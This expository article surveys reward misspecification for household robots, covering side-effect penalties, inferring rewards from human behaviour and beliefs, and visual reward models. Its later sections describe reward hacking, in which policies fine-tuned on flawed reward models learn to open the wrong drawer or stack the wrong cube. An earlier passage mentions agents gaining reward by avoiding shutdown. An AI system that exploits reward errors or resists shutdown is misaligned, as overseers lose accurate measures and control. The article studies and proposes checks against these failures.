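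The method failed with a vase that stood far from the resident's usual path. The resident would have left that vase alone whether they cared about it or not, so the robot could not infer from the intact vase that they cared, and it walked straight through it. The robot did avoid the vase when the researchers didn't tell it where the resident had started, because some of the resident's possible paths then passed the vase. The method may therefore miss expensive or dangerous things that people keep out of the way.

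The main objection to using this method in homes is that a room also contains things nobody wanted. By this reasoning, dishes in the sink are evidence that the resident likes them there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward tends to favour keeping things as they are, while the written reward usually requires some change. They added the two rewards and tuned a weight to balance them, but that weight could also be wrong. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) attributes household arrangements partly to practicality and habit. A laptop may sit next to the coffee machine only because the socket is there.

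The original algorithm also requires someone to specify how the world works and which features might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced these specifications with learned models and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. Current household research uses the same kind of evidence more narrowly, to decide where to put things. In the benchmark from *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot has to place new objects in a partly filled room, based on what is already there and how the user arranged things before. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) adds the option of not placing an object, which matters when a robot can't tell whether the user arranged things deliberately or just left them there.

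### Penalising side effects

An engineer can also discourage the robot from changing things, without working out what anyone wants. The simplest version penalises any difference from the room's starting state, but this goes wrong when something else in the room moves. In one of the tests by Shah and colleagues, a robot with this penalty broke the toy train to stop it from moving. In a simulated sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, some robots with the same penalty took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it.

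Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot's reward at each step becomes

task reward − β × d,

where d measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world, averaged over all of them. They call this measure relative reachability. A broken vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so d goes up, and a hundred broken vases raise it further.

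Sometimes the robot has to break things to do its task, as in Krakovna and colleagues' example of making an omelette. The strength of the penalty, β, is supposed to let the robot break the eggs but not the vase. Suppose going around the vase costs the robot 2 points, breaking it gives d = 0.1, and breaking the eggs gives d = 0.3. The robot spares the vase only if β is above 20. If the omelette is worth 50 points, the robot makes it as long as β is below about 167, so any β between 20 and 167 works. If the omelette is worth only 5 points, β has to be below about 17, so no value gives both an omelette and an intact vase.

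Krakovna and colleagues tested eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. Nobody could choose β this way for a robot in a home, because an engineer who could measure the user's true preferences could have the robot pursue them directly.

"Doing nothing" needs a careful definition too. Suppose a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot may put the vase back afterwards, since the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solves this but creates a different problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty for spilling it disappears. A robot that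 would drop the mug it is holding if its motors stopped is in a similar position.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. They give the robot a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could do on them compared with doing nothing:

reward = task reward − λ × (total change in achievable extra reward) / (total achievable extra reward when doing nothing)

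A robot that breaks a vase does worse on every extra reward that involves the vase, so the penalty protects the vase even if nobody thought of it. As few as five random reward functions were enough in the grid worlds tested. The penalty also counts gains, to discourage the robot from avoiding being switched off, which would make it better able to pursue all its rewards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) counts only losses, which leaves the robot freer to make improvements but no longer penalizes what it gains by avoiding shutdown.

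The result again depends on a weight, λ. In one of the tests, the side effects returned when λ was small. With λ above 1, the robot never finished its task in any environment where finishing ended the episode, because it could no longer pursue its extra rewards after that, and the penalty for losing them outweighed the task reward of 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the robot becomes useful. That is safer than starting low, but in the example of the 5-point omelette, the robot would still end up breaking the vase.

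*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that these penalties protect the robot's own options and not those of the people around it. If a robot parks a resident's wheelchair on the far side of the room, the penalty may be tiny because the robot can push it back at any time, even though the resident is stuck. The paper proposes instead limiting harm to the person first, and letting the robot pursue its task only within that limit.

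The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a method for training vision-language-action models to maximise task success while keeping each safety cost within a budget. A budget may be easier to choose than a weight, since a user can say how many spills a year they would tolerate. But an engineer still has to define each cost, and the method doesn't limit hazards the engineer leaves out. Penalties learned from people can also depend on an engineer's choices. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) trained simulated robots to predict which actions people would object to, such as breaking a vase, but an engineer still had to tune by hand the fixed weights that combined the learned penalty with the task reward.

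Fan and colleagues also trained one model on simulated tabletop tasks to favour runs that met their safety conditions, and its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. The eight conditions cover tilting a held object, but not actual spills, heat damage or closeness to people, which would need further signals from the simulator.

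## How do teaching and mistaken beliefs give the robot the wrong reward?

If an engineer forgets to write down a spill penalty, the robot might still infer one from how people behave. But that inference needs a model of the person. When a user guides the robot's arm past the laptop, the software has to assume something about which other routes the user saw, whether they were trying to teach, and what they thought would happen to the coffee. A wrong assumption about any of these can produce the wrong weights even if the user's hand never slips. (People may also neglect a feature while teaching, which a robot can sometimes put right by asking.)

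### Options the person never saw

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

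As an invented example, suppose the software considers two equally likely kinds of shopper. One values the flashy pack 2 points above the dull one, and the other values it 2 points below. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, they buy the flashy pack with probability 0.88 and 0.12 respectively. One purchase therefore raises the probability that this shopper prefers the flashy pack from 0.5 to 0.88, and three purchases raise it to 0.998. Because the software has the wrong list of options, more purchases make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. If the software knew that the shopper had seen only the flashy pack, it would expect both kinds of shopper to buy it, and the probability would stay at 0.5 however many purchases it observed.

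The mug robot can make the same mistake. If a chair blocks the way around the desk, the user has to guide the arm over the laptop. Software that assumes both routes were open will infer that the user probably cares little about the laptop, just as it would after a slip.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on grid maps with patches of lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available, and the robot inferred a reward from it using a different list of options. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

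| Robot's list compared with the person's real options | Could the person choose the best option on either list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the error usually didn't change the robot's route. If the best option is on both lists, the person makes the same choice whichever list is the real one. Swapping the lists therefore turns a loss into an equal gain, which is why the figures are 0.04 and −0.04. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if each pair of lists is as likely in one order as in the other, though a particular error can still do harm.

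The errors in the last row can make the robot infer the opposite of what the person prefers. The highest regret in that row was 24.7. In one example, the person can take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The robot's list leaves out the worse route but includes shorter ones with less lava, which the person could not take. The chosen route is the worst on that list, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and long walks. When the list also includes the route the person rejected, the robot still misjudges their view of long walks but correctly infers that they dislike lava.

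Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options rather than too few. That advice would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to add an option. The shopper had rejected nothing, so the list contained no worse pack to show what they disliked. The main experiment also used random lists, but people's blind spots follow patterns. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so missed one that avoided the lava. The robot's list included that route, and this one extra option caused a regret of 0.666.

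### Teaching or simply acting

A person who knows that the robot is learning may act differently from someone who just wants the job done. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call people literal if they simply do the task well, and pedagogic if they choose actions that will teach the robot. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it may do so too.

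Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes a literal person, the probability that the grass is off limits rises to two thirds. If it assumes a teacher, the probability rises to 1, because a teacher would have used the grass if they could. So if the robot mistook a literal person who happened to take the pavement for a teacher, it would never cross the lawn, even if the grass were allowed.

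Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer to assume people are literal. Let U(person, robot) be the payoff that the two share. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot does as well as possible with the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person adapts their behaviour to a literal robot and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

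They also tried both robots on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. The people crossed grids with three colours of tile, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. In one condition, people played as normal. In the other, the experimenters told them that a learner would see their demonstration and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The literal robot guessed the reward more accurately in both conditions, although its lead was not statistically significant when people were trying to teach.

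The pedagogic robot did better with simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was how real people teach. Only 70% of the real teachers fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When the simulation used that mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance with real people.

A model can predict people's actions better than another model and still be worse for inferring their rewards. Milli and Dragan construct such a case, in which the better predictor's advantage comes from predicting how often people make a choice that already reveals their reward. An engineer who judges models by how well they predict demonstrations could therefore install the one that is worse for inferring rewards.

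### Mistaken beliefs about the robot or the home

People can see every option and still choose badly because they are wrong about what will happen. In the first kitchen, the direct route has a 5% risk of a spill, and the detour, which takes ten seconds longer, has a 1% risk. If the user thinks the robot is so steady that both routes have a 1% risk, they will score the direct route at −3 and the detour at −4, and tell the robot to take the direct route. The robot, which uses the real risks, will infer a spill penalty below 0.25. It will then carry coffee past the laptop from then on, with a regret of 3 each time.

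The opposite belief makes the robot too careful. A user who thinks the direct route has a 20% risk will ask for the detour if their spill penalty is above about 0.05, but the robot will infer a penalty above 0.25.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum that can get stuck on hardwood and therefore skips the living room. A user who doesn't know this gives it a low rating. Gong and Zhang's method infers the user's reward and beliefs together. It assumes that the user works out what the robot ought to do, given both, and rates the robot by how closely it matches:

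expected rating = highest rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability of one of the robot's n actions under the behaviour the user expects. If the highest rating is 10 and the robot makes two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating is 3. The software then searches for rewards and beliefs that fit the actual ratings. Gong and Zhang tried the method in a simulation and in a user study where a robot's appearance gave people false impressions of it. The method recovered people's preferences better than methods that assumed their beliefs were correct. Those other methods sometimes learned the opposite of what people wanted.

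In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether people's beliefs change the feedback they give. In their randomised trial, 211 people, mostly students, helped plan an elf's route to a cookie across a map full of holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and others read that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf move. People gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and placing obstacles to interrupt it.

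The message about stable ground lowered people's estimates of the danger, which in turn shifted their feedback towards the routes that suit stable ground by an average of 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not help a robot whose user holds a mistaken belief. The messages also affected feedback in ways that the danger estimates did not capture, perhaps because some people went along with what they read.

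Shaheen and colleagues did not train a robot on the feedback, so their trial did not measure how wrong the learned reward would be. Users may also correct their beliefs by watching the robot work, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a nervous user might always stop the robot before it can show that the shortcut is safe.

### How far a small error can throw the reward off

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong an inferred reward can be when the assumed model of behaviour is only slightly wrong. They use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. For the noisily rational model, and for many others, they prove the following:

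- **Behaviour.** Allow people's behaviour to differ from the model by some amount, however small. If the set of possible rewards is broad enough, no bound below 1 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is then guaranteed.
- **Discount rate.** This is the rate at which a person values later rewards less than earlier ones. If the assumed rate is wrong at all, no bound below 0.5 is guaranteed.
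- **How the world works.** If the assumed probabilities of what each action leads to are wrong at all, again no bound below 0.5 is guaranteed.

The last two results need an unrestricted set of possible rewards, and the one about discounting also needs a world where actions make some difference. By contrast, a wrong value of β does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

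The mug example shows why small errors can matter so much. With β = 1, a user who prefers the detour by 0.01 points takes it 50.25% of the time, and a user who prefers the direct route by the same amount takes the detour 49.75% of the time. Their rewards are opposite, yet their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. Neither user would mind much if the robot mistook one for the other, but errors about how the world works can be more serious. Misjudging the chance of a spill by one percentage point changes a route's score by 1, as much as ten seconds of waiting. For a fire with a penalty of 10,000, an error of 0.01 percentage points has the same effect. If rewards can be any size, any error, however small, will matter under some reward.

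These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward is still among them. When the mug robot's software allowed only two weights for closeness, the worst possible error was choosing the wrong one.

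Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that software cannot learn both the reward and the model of behaviour from the same data just by preferring the simplest combination. Gong and Zhang's method avoids this problem by assuming that people turn beliefs into ratings in a particular way, but that assumption could also be wrong.

### Asking people to write the objective

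A user could instead state the objective directly. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested how well people without AI expertise can do this. In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video they specified a goal by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and a reward by giving points to combinations of facts and actions. A reward counted as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video.

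| Version | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos also showed when a fact stopped being true | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts alone | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The most common mistake with goals was to include something that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. Clearer videos removed most of the difference, but people still found goals easier. In the main study, they rated the workload at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and took an average of 82 seconds for goals and 149 for rewards. When a separate group of 15 people had to pick the video that matched a given objective, they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

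People were therefore about as good at writing rewards as at writing goals, but at least a third of the rewards were wrong in every version, although each task involved only six or seven facts. The test was also lenient, because a reward passed if it produced the right behaviour in one setting. In the first kitchen, the largest spill penalty that would have passed was fourteen times the smallest. The tasks involved no chance events, so nobody had to weigh a risk.

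### Expectations in place of a reward

Someone who writes a reward has to predict what the robot will do with it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) base their definition of misspecification on this prediction in *Expectation Alignment*. The user starts with expectations, for example that the robot will reach the desk and never touch the laptop. Formally, each expectation bounds how often the robot visits certain states, with later visits counting for less. The user then writes a reward that would lead the robot to meet every expectation if the task worked as they believe. The reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the actual task breaks at least one expectation.

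They prove that in some tasks no single reward can satisfy the user's expectations in both the user's model of the task and the robot's. The proof uses a robot with two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed up which is which, so every reward that looks right to the user makes the robot press the wrong switch.

Mechergui and Sreedharan have the robot work backwards from the written reward to the user's expectations. Using the user's model of the task, the robot finds the states that every optimal policy visits, which may be goals, and the states that none visits, which may be places to avoid. It then looks for a policy in the real task that reaches all the possible goals and stays out of all the places the user may want avoided. If no such policy exists, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict.

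On simulated grids of up to 144 squares, the method asked an average of between 1.4 and 14.25 questions and violated none of the user's expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the user wants, violated an average of between 0.9 and 6. But this version could not ask questions, and the simulated users always answered the first method's questions correctly. Both methods also had an exact copy of the user's mistaken model, which a robot in a real home would have to learn.

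### Does the user have one true reward?

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude from the switches that it makes no sense to speak of a true reward function. Other evidence supports this view. In the elf trial, people with the same goal gave different feedback because they held different beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues also cite research showing that people's judgements depend on context, so a user may not have a settled view of how much delay is acceptable to avoid a spill until someone asks.

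One can reply that the true reward is a modelling device that provides a standard for judging the robot, and that nobody has to find it in the user's head. Without such a standard, Freedman and colleagues could not say that an inference was reversed, and Skalse and Abate, who assume a true reward from the start, could not measure an error. Similarly, the researchers in the elf trial had to hold the goal fixed to show that beliefs were changing the feedback.

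The switch example is also weaker evidence against a true reward than it first appears. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to actions, and the robot can take no action after it has pressed a switch, so the reward can only favour one switch over the other. If the reward could depend on the final state, giving a point for ending up safe would work in both models. The user would expect the robot to press one switch, and the robot would press the other and arrive where the user wanted. The theorem is still a fair warning about rewards for particular actions, and Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people often build their own strategy into a reward. But in this example the user wants the same outcome throughout, and a robot could pursue that outcome while correcting for the user's mistake about the switches.

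A reward that weighs time against spills works less well for a user whose trade-offs are unstable. If the user would wait 1,000 seconds to avoid a spill on Monday but only 100 on Tuesday, a single weight fitted to both days will suit neither. The user may find it easier to state and stick to an expectation such as "never cross the keyboard". However, the robot either meets an expectation or breaks it, so when it cannot meet them all, it cannot determine from the expectations alone which failure would be worse.

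### Changing the home instead

In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) change the robot's surroundings rather than its objective. In their example, someone asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose, which the person did not know it could do. Water shatters the hot lamps, and the sparks start a fire. Removing the hose beforehand would have prevented this.

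Goal State Divergence is the set of facts that are true in only one of two final states, the one the user expects and the one the robot reaches. If the user expects only a mug on the desk, and the robot leaves a mug on the desk, a wet laptop and an open kitchen door, the divergence contains two facts. The robot usually can't know which plan the user has in mind, so the software calculates the smallest and largest divergence over all the plans that would achieve the goal. It then looks for the fewest changes to the starting arrangement that make the smallest divergence zero and keep the largest within a chosen limit.

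Counting facts gives the open door the same weight as the wet laptop. The largest divergence also covers plans that no sensible robot would follow, so moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would not reduce it, because the robot could still fetch the hose. The method again requires the user's model of the robot. Sikes and colleagues tested only its speed, on standard planning puzzles. On block-stacking puzzles, it took about 72 to 118 seconds, while trying the possible changes one at a time took 387 to 454 seconds.

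A household can use the idea without the software. For example, putting the coffee in a mug with a tight lid removes the spill risk from both routes. The direct route then scores −2 and the detour −3 whatever the spill penalty is, so the user and the robot agree on the direct route even if their spill penalties differ.

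## What goes wrong when the reward is a model that judges camera images?

A household robot often cannot measure what a written reward depends on, such as whether a towel is folded or how far a drawer is open. A visual reward model estimates the result from video, so nobody has to watch and score every attempt. Its weights for time, spills and laptops come from its training examples rather than being set by hand, which makes a wrong weight harder to find than one in a planner's code.

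### How a network learns to score a video

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which can already answer questions about pictures, to grade a robot's whole attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means the final state shows no progress on the instruction, and a 5 means it meets every requirement.

Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues used them to create examples of failure. Sometimes they kept the video and changed the instruction. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot earns partial credit if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished, and added recordings with real failures and human scores. When they left out the manufactured failures, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

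The grade depends only on how the attempt ends. A robot that carries coffee over a laptop and sets it down without spilling should get a 5, and so should one that goes around the laptop. Even a model that applied this scale perfectly would put no weight on how close the coffee came to the laptop.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with three outputs: the robot's progress at each video frame, from 0 to 1; the probability that it has succeeded; and, given two videos, which one shows the task done better. In a successful demonstration, each frame's progress label is the share of the video that has passed, so the middle frame is labelled 0.5. Failed attempts usually have no such labels, so the model learns from them by comparison. It is trained to rank a success above a failure, a video that matches the instruction above one that does not, and a video that runs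 forwards above one that partly runs backwards. The training set contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The progress labels do not distinguish a careful demonstration from a careless one if both finish the task.

### From scores to a new policy

To fine-tune a policy, engineers let the robot attempt the task many times while the reward model scores the recordings. A learning algorithm then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, and the robot tries again. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues did this on a real arm, the robot lost one point per time step and regained points equal to its predicted progress, and each attempt ended once the predicted probability of success passed 0.6.

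This can work well. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks with different sources of reward, and measured success over 20 trials each:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward (larger model) | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On another robot arm, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer as the reward and raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training. With RoboReward, the success rate reached only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

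### How accurate the scores are

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and tests 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Engineers use reward models to fine-tune policies, and also to filter training data, choose between possible actions, detect failures and decide when a robot should ask a person for help.

The best models were good at judging finished attempts. Among attempts at the same task, three of them gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for random choice. Full successes were about twice as common as usual in the tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest.

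Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. When the robot lost progress from one second to the next, Robometer's score fell 26% of the time and RoboReward's 4%. The score from one version of Robo-Dopamine fell in 52% of these setbacks, but only 16% of its drops matched a real setback. Wrong placements were especially hard to detect, because a robot putting a cup on the wrong shelf moves much like one putting it on the right shelf. None of the models could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. When a view showed nothing relevant, most of the models asked to compare two frames still reported progress.

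A common test of a reward model checks whether its scores rise over the course of successful videos. A score that only measured elapsed time would pass perfectly. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on how hard engineers optimise against it. Ranking finished videos requires less accuracy than fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the policy in whatever way raises the score, including ways that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

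### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a policy trains against a reward model that judges camera images. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened that drawer more than 20 millimetres further without completing the task. The policy first learned from demonstrations, after which it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

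Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. The rows below differ only in the reward, and the last row uses the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer opened.

| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training procedure | +5.7 | +11.1 |
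| RoboReward (larger model) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All four looked good on success rate alone, but training on Robometer led to a wrong-drawer failure rate 9.2 points higher than training on true completion did (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0).

Attempts that opened both the middle and upper drawers still counted as successes, and across eight Robometer runs they made up about half of the gain. True completion rose by 10.8 points, but the share of attempts that opened the middle drawer and left the upper one alone rose by only 4.8 points.

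Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The difference between the two rewards in wrong-drawer failures was large enough to be reliable, but the difference in success was not.

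### Why success and failure rise together

Suppose the learning algorithm raises the average score but pays a penalty for moving away from the policy's original behaviour. The best policy for that trade-off follows a simple rule:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / temperature)

The temperature is the strength of the penalty, so training optimizes the reward more strongly when the temperature is lower. The rule has the same form as the noisily rational model, with 1/temperature in place of β.

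For an invented example, say that a policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, acts on the wrong object in 15%, and fails in some other way in 65%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the three products are

0.20 × exp(1.6) = 0.99, 0.15 × exp(1.5) = 0.67, 0.65 × exp(0.4) = 0.97.

Dividing each by their total, 2.63, gives the new shares. The table adds two lower temperatures.

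| Temperature | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 26% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 22% | 0% |

The reward model correctly ranks success above acting on the wrong object, but both become more common at first. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common whenever it scores above the average score of the outcomes it can replace. That average is 0.40 here, because most attempts are failures that achieve little. Acting on the wrong object scores far higher, so it replaces some of those failures.

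Harder training eventually helps in this example, but only because success has the higher score. If the two top scores were swapped, success would rise to 46% at a temperature of 0.2, then fall to 33% at 0.05, where the robot would act on the wrong object the other 67% of the time. Luo and colleagues saw this in simpler experiments, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered the arm. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

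The real scores on the drawer task resembled the invented ones. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The rule is only approximate for full fine-tuning, because a policy can also learn new movements. But in the simpler experiments, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

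Policies often already make many of these mistakes. *Body and Soul* (2026) estimates, from an audit of 193 failed attempts by one robot model, that the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of its failures.

### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures. A standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring would give 0.5. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good, but against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539.

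The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 were of other kinds, against which Robometer's AUROC was 0.914:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

The easy failures therefore hid the hard ones. Lee and colleagues had found that more accurate reward models led to better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. That result still holds for success rates on their tasks, but the correlation would not reveal a particular failure that becomes more common as the success rate rises. Luo and colleagues also cite a proof that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

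The mistake arose because Robometer had learned to recognize a drawer opening, but not which drawer the instruction referred to. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer did use the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", it still gave an average of 0.75 to videos in which the middle drawer opened and only 0.60 to those in which the top one did.

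### Predicting the failure before training

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. In a second task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a cube of nearly the same red stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the wrong cube instead of the right one. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for those two outcomes, not between the score for stacking the wrong cube and the average of all attempts.

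Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. When the wrong cube was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks, which rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase when the cubes swapped places, or when the wrong cube was sometimes blue, which lowered its average score. In both cases, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

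An engineer can run the same check on another task:

1. Let the initial policy attempt the task, and label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
3. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

The check was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video. It also works on real camera images. On the real arm, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

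Someone still has to decide which failures to look for. A household that labelled the robot's attempts only for wrong drawers would learn nothing about coffee carried over laptops.

### Repairing the reward

Training more gently doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-drawer failures grew at every stage that Luo and colleagues measured. They instead changed the images given to the reward model. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back where it started, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score them. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

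With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as when the reward was based on true completion. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

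A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, made the policy worse. In 85 of its 88 successes, the initial policy had nudged another drawer farther than that, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them. Successes fell to 25 out of 512.

In a home, the reset that removes credit for moving the wrong thing also hides damage. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the reset stands the vase up again before the reward model sees the result. The method also needs a simulator, although the finished policy can run on a real robot.

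Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise success, using 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. In a variant of the drawer task, training with the classifier's output as the only reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying that output by Robometer's score gave no further benefit, so the improvement in this task came from the labels.

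### Should reward models see more bad behaviour?

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue in *Position* (2026) that visual reward models score attempts too highly because they are trained on too few failed, clumsy and dangerous ones. Researchers tend to discard recordings of such attempts because a policy that learns by imitation needs good examples, but a reward model also needs bad examples to learn which differences matter.

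They compared three reward models with human evaluators on real robot videos. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts as people did. For using tools, the figure was 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, but two of the models kept raising the score. In another, the robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three gave it high scores. (The test did not include RoboReward or Robometer.)

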